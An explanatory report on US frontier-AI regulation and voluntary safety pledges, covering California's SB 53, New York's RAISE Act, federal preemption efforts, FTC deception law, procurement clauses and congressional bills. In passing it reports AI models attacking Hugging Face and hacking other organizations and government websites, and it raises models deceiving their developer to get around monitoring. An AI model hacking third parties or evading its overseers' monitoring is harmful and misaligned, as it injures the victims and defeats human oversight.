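The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's executive order, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill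 or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The table sets the Seoul promise on risk thresholds beside the matching parts of the law.

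| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | The company defines the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | The company describes how it sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Unsafe models | The company does not develop or deploy a model if it cannot bring the risk below the threshold | The company describes how it reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model |
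| Changes to the framework | The company explains them in public | The company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Failure to follow the framework | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |

California made the framework enforceable but left out the promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company has to hold one back only if its own framework says so. For example, if a company's framework rules out releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the state's attorney general could sue the company for releasing one. The attorney general would have little basis to sue if the framework said only that the company "may consider" a delay, as many frameworks do.

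A second rule bars large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, and bars all frontier developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk from their models. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a company that wrongly reported that its alarms were working would probably be exempt if it had tested them the week before, but not if its engineers had told managers that the alarms were off.

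Outsiders would rarely know about the engineers' warning, so the law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems within the company.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size, equal to 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from large developers, so a smaller company that breaks the honesty rule faces no fine under this law. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Late amendments cut that figure, added the good-faith exemption, and made companies' assessments of internal models confidential, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

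The same amendments narrowed the incidents that companies must report. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the attack may not count as a reportable incident. It might still count if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

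### How companies can limit what they owe

A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less, as Google did before Europe's disinformation code gained legal force. Anthropic instead published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law, and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it could argue that it had not violated the law. A court might disagree, since the law defines a framework as a company's documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, which could include both documents. No court is known to have ruled on this.

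The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, according to *Fortune*. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the framework called for extra safeguards against misbehavior by models with that rating. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. In 2024 such a dispute would have put only OpenAI's reputation at risk, but under the law the company could also be fined. The attorney general is not publicly known to have fined OpenAI or anyone else under the law. An ambiguous framework still helps the company that wrote it, particularly if a court accepts the company's reading as reasonable.

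### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, it would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on December 19 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

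The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, while the final law uses California's definition. The amendments also removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. The law firm Davis Polk writes that large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a safety framework. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

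New York could still end up with the tougher system because its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, can both write rules under the law and enforce it. The department might, for example, specify what a company must do before calling an outside assessor independent. California gave no agency comparable power over frameworks. But New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has had to comply with it yet.

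Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to block state AI laws or replace them with a single national standard. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1. That November, when congressional leaders were considering another attempt, 36 state attorneys general from both parties urged them to leave states free to respond to new harms while Congress had no rules of its own.

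On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also raised the possibility of using federal funding to pressure the states. But a president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

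In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have created federal requirements for frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these requirements with those of the states. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies stronger powers.

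None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and California's SB 53 remained in force. Its drafters included a provision that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. Newsom had presented the law as a model for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

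The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) explains how it judges deception. The agency must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

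Suppose a company's website tells customers that independent experts test every model for hacking ability before release. A hospital buys access partly for that reason, but no outsider tested the last two models. The claim was specific, false and likely to influence a purchase, so the FTC would have a strong case. If the company had said only that it "works with outside experts as appropriate", the agency could hardly prove the claim false, because the company decides what is appropriate. Lawyers therefore have a reason to remove the details that would make a safety pledge useful.

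Broken promises about the future can also be hard to treat as deception. A company that sincerely planned to hire an auditor but failed to find one has broken its word, but it may not have deceived anybody. The case for deception would be stronger if the company had never intended to hire one, or kept advertising the plan after dropping it.

The FTC would also have to link a promise made at the White House to a customer's decision. Few ordinary chatbot users have read the Accord, but the link is much easier to prove if a company repeats the Accord's promises in its sales material.

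The FTC has enforced a voluntary framework this way before. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could join Safe Harbor, an arrangement that let them receive personal data from Europe if they publicly certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. The FTC could treat a false certification as deception, and it brought dozens of cases. In 2011 it accused Google of breaking the principles when it used Gmail customers' information to launch Buzz, a social network. Most of the other cases concerned companies that claimed to be members after their certification had lapsed, which is much easier to prove than bad privacy practice. The Accord has no comparable certificate, but the government could ask each signatory to publish one every year, with a list of what it had done.

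The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under the FTC Act alone. It usually negotiates an order, which may last 20 years, and can seek large fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over broken privacy promises, and the order became final in 2012. In 2019, the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. California's honesty rule, by contrast, provides for a fine for the first offense but exempts honest mistakes.

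### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

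The FTC has not said publicly what violations it suspects, and a subpoena is a request for evidence, not an accusation. If it is investigating deception, it will presumably compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with what their staff knew. That would test whether safety promises can bind a company.

The agency could instead argue that the companies acted unfairly. It would need to show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury, that people could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. The organizations that the companies' models hacked had little chance of avoiding the attacks. An unfairness case would not depend on any promise, so the FTC could win without establishing anything about a pledge's legal force.

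The FTC's Andrew Ferguson also sits on the task force that oversees the Accord. His seat there could help the agency notice a broken promise, but it could also make enforcement awkward, since a case against a signatory would show that an agreement the president praised had failed.

### Writing promises into contracts

An agency could make the Accord enforceable against its own suppliers by copying the terms into its contracts. For instance, it could accept bids only from companies that employ an external auditor, and require the winner to deliver the auditor's report before each new model goes into use. If the report did not arrive, the agency could withhold payment or cancel the contract. A supplier that knowingly lied about the audit to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. That law also lets an employee who exposes the lie sue on the government's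 behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

The Pentagon turned voluntary cybersecurity guidelines into binding requirements by making them a condition of its contracts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published the guidelines, and the Pentagon gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. In May 2025 the defense company Raytheon and a buyer of part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met such requirements.

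The Trump administration has also used contracts to influence AI models, but not to enforce safety promises. Its July 2025 order on ideological bias told agencies to charge a supplier for removing its model if they ended its contract for noncompliance. A safety clause could work the same way, but no agency is publicly known to have made the Accord's terms a condition of a purchase.

Procurement can also weaken a company's safety rules. In a dispute in early 2026, the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The California law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A contract that barred a developer from disclosing an incident on a classified network might therefore override its duty to report the incident to the state.

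A developer that earns most of its money from consumers and private firms could decide that a contract with a strict safety clause is not worth the audit.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could apply the same duties to every company. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. House members proposed these compulsory outside audits two months before the Accord's signatories promised to hire auditors. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to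 add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

In the Senate, the most promising talks were between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. A few days earlier, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Ashley Gold, 2026) had reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that the committee could not take up a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI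 safety talks stall out in Senate*).

That same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a different bill immediately. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, whereas the administration's testing framework asks for up to 30 days and lets companies decline. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for incidents that posed an imminent threat to national security.

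Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote unless somebody objects. Cruz objected, which blocked the bill. He said it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the objection is not evidence of how many senators opposed it. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

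Republicans were divided over compulsory rules. In an article published the same day, Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before release. Two weeks earlier, Solender (2026) had reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley was pressing for a vote on a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

### Do pledges prepare the way for laws or delay them?

The Accord's signatories were having lunch at the White House on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, saw convening the industry and finding out which rules it could work with as "getting the process started". But Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who sponsored the bill with Warner, doubted that companies preparing for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders.

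California's law is the best evidence for Tillis's view. It requires a document that leading companies already published, so the idea was hard to call impractical. A company that already had a framework lost little and could expect its competitors to face the same duty. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

However, the law mostly requires what the best companies were already doing. The most demanding Seoul promise, to hold back a model whose risks are too high, did not become a legal duty in California or New York, though legislators in both states had passed bills with a similar rule. The pledges may have limited the laws as well as laid the groundwork for them, by making it easy for a governor to accept publication requirements and nothing stricter. This is hard to prove, because many companies and investors had lobbied against the stricter bills, and the governors had their own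 objections.

There is some evidence that the Accord relieved pressure on Congress to pass a law. After the lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to any legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its "layers of internal and external review". But the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled before the companies signed, and Congress has a long record of failing to regulate technology. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report from two weeks before the signing, notes that a bipartisan bill on children's safety online had stalled repeatedly and that a Senate working group's 2024 report on AI led to little. Congress would probably have passed nothing that September even without the Accord. The greater risk is that the Accord will delay future legislation, because opponents of a bill can now argue that Congress should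 wait to see whether the auditors and board committees work.

Some companies want Congress to adopt the state laws. 高 reported in August that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants states such as California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws and Congress to then make that common standard national. Congress would not have to start from nothing, and the duty to follow a published framework would become part of federal law. This could also prevent other states from adding the rule on dangerous models that California and New York left out. Anthropic opposes overriding the state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong.

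## Why have some companies tired of new requests?

Many of the companies now asking for a single federal law have been making voluntary promises for more than three years. There is little direct evidence that they are tired of doing so. In 2026 executives and lobbyists complained mainly that US policy on new models was unpredictable. The best-documented refusal, Meta's rejection of the EU's code of practice, was about the legal consequences of signing.

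### Twelve requests to one company

Microsoft received most of the major requests. The table lists twelve of them.

| Date | Who asked | Subject | Did Microsoft accept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | White House | The 2023 commitments | Yes |
| October 2023 | British government | Publishing safety policies before the Bletchley summit | Yes |
| February 2024 | Technology companies, at the Munich Security Conference | Deceptive AI content about elections | Yes |
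| May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | The Seoul commitments | Yes |
| September 2024 | White House | Sexual images made or shared without consent | Yes |
| September 2024 | European Commission | The AI Pact, on preparing early for the AI Act | Yes |
| February 2025 | OECD | Reporting on the G7 code | Yes |
| June 2025 | White House | AI education for young people and teachers | Yes |
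| July 2025 | European Commission | The code of practice for general-purpose models | Yes |
| March 2026 | White House | The cost of electricity for data centers | Yes |
| May 2026 | US Commerce Department | Government tests of models before release | Yes |
| September 2026 | White House | The Accord | Attended the lunch but did not sign |

The government has not published a list of companies that accepted the testing framework of August 2026, so it is unclear whether Microsoft did.

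Companies drew up the election accord themselves, without a government convening them. Its 20 original signatories promised to work on detecting and labeling deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video of candidates, but they did not promise to remove all such content. In the September 2024 commitments on sexual images, Microsoft, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI promised to test their models against misuse for making such images, and to remove nude images from training data only where they considered it appropriate.

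The education pledge called for companies to provide resources such as teaching materials, tools and training over four years. Such promises can also please a government while requiring little of companies. That September, the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Apple backed an AI initiative led by the first lady, Melania Trump. The Irish Times' *Big Tech bosses court favour with Trumps at White House dinner* (2025) described an industry rushing to "curry favour with the administration".

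The electricity pledge could cost companies far more. They promised to pay for the new power supplies and grid connections that their data centers need, so that these costs would not raise household bills. But Microsoft had already announced in January 2026 that it would pay rates high enough to cover its data centers' costs, so the March pledge committed it to little that was new.

Twelve requests in just over three years is about one every three months. The burden on any one group of employees is smaller than that rate suggests, because different people test models for hacking ability and negotiate electricity rates. Seven of the twelve requests deal mainly with testing advanced models and managing their risks, and any fatigue among safety staff would come mostly from those.

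### How direct is the evidence of weariness?

No named executive at a leading AI company appears to have said publicly that the company is tired of voluntary requests. The closest statements on the record come from people who speak for the industry or study it. In May 2026 Daniel Castro, who heads a think tank funded by companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, told Politico he wished the administration would let people study and comment on proposals before officials raised them in public (*White House’s ‘lack of organization’ has AI lobbyists fretting*, 2026).

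Officials had just sent the industry contradictory signals about the executive order that Trump later signed in June. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the measures being considered to the government's approval process for prescription drugs. A day later, senior officials told industry leaders that they had not made a final decision on compulsory review, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the strategy empowered innovators and "not bureaucracy".

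The anonymous complaints are stronger. A policy adviser told Politico that companies were exasperated by conflicting accounts of when the order would be ready. Another described "a lot of hurry up … slow down", partly about the Pentagon's process for buying AI. But three lobbyists said they were fine with the government examining new models, as long as the process was voluntary and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran it. They were therefore asking for a voluntary arrangement rather than complaining that there were too many.

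The complaints grew in June, after the government forced two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described an administration that opposed regulation but shaped the industry case by case, without clear rules. Paul Lekas, head of global public policy at the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said on the record that there was "a real need for a formal process". He wanted to avoid releases that depended on a one-off license, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which summarizes another Politico report.

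The claim that some companies missed Biden's rules also comes from that report. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described some in the industry as "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation". In The Next Web's account, executives said only that the administration's improvised approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, which a company can believe without wanting Biden's rules back. The comparison is fair in one respect, because Biden's 2023 order made developers report test results but did not block releases.

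Saif Khan, who had worked in Biden's Commerce Department and was one of the harshest critics on the record, called the result "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That turned out to be too strong. The day before The Next Web published its account, the government had let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, and two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who was about to join OpenAI, thought the administration was probably overreacting to concerns that were "100 percent legitimate".

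Companies may be unhappy even though none has complained by name. An adviser who works with major AI developers said that companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells" because they feared that pushing the White House too hard could bring export controls or other retaliation. Companies with that fear would be unlikely to complain publicly about a request from the president.

Any remaining signs of fatigue have to be inferred from what companies did. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have explained publicly why it did not sign the Accord. Fatigue is one of several possible reasons. Another is that Jeff Bezos, who attended the lunch, is Amazon's executive chair and not its chief executive, so he may not have come prepared to commit the company.

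Microsoft probably did not object to the Accord's main ideas, since its own December proposal goes further. If Microsoft hires an outside auditor and sets up a board committee anyway, cost will seem unlikely to be the reason it did not sign.

### Repeated work and changing governments

The requests overlap a great deal. At least four of the twelve that Microsoft received involve outsiders examining its models or safeguards: the 2023 commitments, the EU code, the agreement with the Commerce Department and the Accord. If an independent laboratory spent a month testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could cite the results in a public report and perhaps use them for the EU code. The Commerce Department would still want to run its own tests, and an auditor under the Accord would examine the company's controls as well as the model. The company would avoid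 repeating some of the testing but would have to explain the results to several audiences.

Meta has come closest to citing duplicated work as a reason for not signing an agreement. When it stayed out of the EU's AI Pact in September 2024, it said it was concentrating on complying with the AI Act itself and might join the Pact later. That is a sensible reason to skip a voluntary pact meant to prepare companies for a law that will apply anyway.

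In other cases, duplication can make signing easier. A company that already tests its models gives up little by promising to test them again, which may help to explain why six companies accepted the Accord within days. Duplication therefore explains companies' irritation better than it explains refusals to sign. It creates more work when each request has its own definitions and deadlines, because staff then have to work out whether the same test or incident counts under each one.

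Signing can also lead to more requests. On the day of the signing, Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was not meant to be "the only thing that we will ever do", according to Stan. Nine weeks later, the six signatories accepted deadlines, The Jerusalem Post reported. Those deadlines do not apply to Microsoft or Amazon.

A company may also worry about what happens to a promise when the government changes. The commitments that companies made to Biden in 2023 were still in place when Trump returned to office. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed a reference to the commitments from its website, and Anthropic then said it still stood by them. An old promise may become awkward to advertise, though Anthropic did not give the change of president as its reason for removing the text.

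Companies also have to consider how the next government might use a new promise. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported in May that David Sacks feared voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Lobbyists also told Politico that compulsory vetting might come if models became more capable or Democrats took power, and an adviser said some companies were weighing whether to take part in voluntary tests to prepare.

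The same prospect can therefore lead one company to refuse to help build a testing system that a stricter government could inherit, and another to join early to learn how the system works and influence it. By October, industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). After Democrats won races across the country in November, some tech leaders began planning a "dramatic shift in strategy", according to a Washington Post article quoted in *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (Political Wire, 2026).

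So far, a change of president has not stopped the largest companies from signing. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic made promises to Biden in 2023 and to Trump in 2026. Fear of a later government seems to have affected the dispute over testing more than companies' willingness to make general pledges.

### Rivals and legal exposure

A company that signs an agreement may lose business to one that does not. That concern helped lead Anthropic to give up its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

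The Accord is a weaker case. Its signatories signed it knowing that Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers would not be bound. The four layers of safeguards are a small burden compared with a long pause. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the Accord gives signatories no access to their competitors' audits and no way to check companies that stayed out.

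Companies can also suffer from a competitor's carelessness. Lekas warned that if AI companies could not agree on a standard approach to safety, the government would keep treating them unpredictably. On that view, a company has reason to want its competitors to sign even if their promises bring it no customers, because a serious incident at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them.

Legal exposure explains Meta's refusal to sign the EU code better than the presence of competitors does. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, included measures that went far beyond the AI Act, and would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe. He objected to the code's contents and did not mention how many other promises Meta had made.

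The difference between the code and the Act could matter in a dispute. For example, the code generally requires outside evaluators to test the most advanced models. A signatory that relied on its own staff without qualifying for an exception would have broken that commitment. A company that had not signed could still argue that its internal tests satisfied the Act's more general wording.

Meta's other decisions fit this explanation fairly well. It accepted the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord, none of which a regulator can enforce directly. It refused the code, which regulators can use to judge compliance with a law. But it also stayed out of the AI Pact, which had no penalties, so Meta may simply have been more reluctant to sign European texts.

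Google, Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same law as Meta and signed the whole code, so fear of legal exposure does not always lead to refusal. Meta had more to lose from rules written mainly for closed models, because it had released the weights of many of its models and could not control what other people did with them.

Legal exposure is a less convincing explanation for why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord. The risk of a deception case did not deter the six companies that signed, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already facing a federal consumer-protection inquiry.

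### Would one federal law satisfy them?

Some companies and lobbyists do want formal rules. Lekas said in June that the industry was preparing "a coordinated push for an actual framework" and wanted the government to write it into an executive order or a law. In March, before the June dispute, Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reported that lobbyists were turning to Congress after more than a year of concentrating on the White House. The administration had just published a proposal for national AI legislation.

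This lobbying is poor evidence of fatigue with voluntary promises, because much of it concerns state laws. A developer that has to follow separate rules in California, New York and Illinois has a strong reason to want one federal standard, even if it never signed a pledge. A federal law that overrode the state laws would reduce the developer's legal duties, but it would not automatically cancel any promises it made under the Seoul commitments or the Accord.

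Not everyone in the industry wants to start with a law. One lobbyist told Politico that testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should come first, with more formal regulation "only if that doesn't get us as far as we need to go". The lobbyist had not tired of voluntary arrangements and saw them as a way to avoid stricter ones, at least for a time.

Even companies that support a federal law have trouble agreeing on its terms, sometimes within the same company. In October Anthropic proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed overriding them. Its head of public affairs later walked back parts of the bill, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

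### Do complaints of fatigue serve the companies?

A skeptic could say that companies complain about too many or unclear requests because they want fewer duties. The history of the June order gives this view some support. Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks were among those who persuaded the White House to call off the broader version in May, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. The White House called it off hours before the planned signing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Five weeks later, executives were complaining that the government had no proper process.

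People in the industry therefore caused some of that disorder. But the executives who complained in June were anonymous, so they may not have been the ones who fought the order in May. OpenAI had supported the order, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. Because the industry is so divided, its complaints can't be attributed to a single motive.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of technology companies, describes a broader effort to recast regulation as a barrier to innovation. In 2024, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said they would back any candidate who supported their agenda for small technology companies. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that they really wanted access and power. The article is commentary on two investors' motives, so it proves little about a company such as Microsoft that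 has accepted repeated requests.

Many people in the industry are not tired of new requests. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported that founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event in October were delighted that Trump wanted AI companies to police themselves. But most startups have never had to answer a dozen government requests, and self-policing by six large companies places no burden on them.

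One way to tell whether a company is tired of repeated requests or mainly wants fewer duties is to see whether it would welcome a law that replaces those requests with binding rules as strict as its existing promises. A company that mainly wants fewer duties would support only a weaker law, or one that removes state rules without putting much in their place.

Microsoft does well on this test because it supports mandatory government testing, though it has yet to face a detailed bill that would impose costs on it. OpenAI's position is harder to judge. In a public reply to a blog post by OpenAI's chief lobbyist, New York state assembly member Alex Bores called its policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating, Curi reports. OpenAI answered that it has worked with both parties, the administration and statehouses across the country.

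### Officials have tired of the companies too

By October, officials and legislators were complaining about the companies more strongly than the companies complained about them. John Curtis, a Republican senator, told Curi it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Bernie Moreno, another Republican senator, wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative, said the public could not trust billionaires to keep it safe.

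Most of these complaints were about how executives talk, not about broken pledges. Critics especially objected to executives' habit of promising prosperity and warning of catastrophe in the same appearance. Politicians also stood to gain from criticizing an unpopular industry shortly before an election.

The administration had a more specific complaint about Anthropic, which was that Amodei attended the September 29 lunch without disclosing incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about them on October 8 and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once their reviews were complete.

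The Accord sets no deadline for telling the government about an incident, so it did not settle who was right. An official who suspects companies of reporting late will probably ask for a deadline, and the task force is already developing a reporting process with Anthropic's help. The companies also want more clarity. The task force's next request could save them some work if it specifies which incidents count, whom to tell and how many hours a company has.
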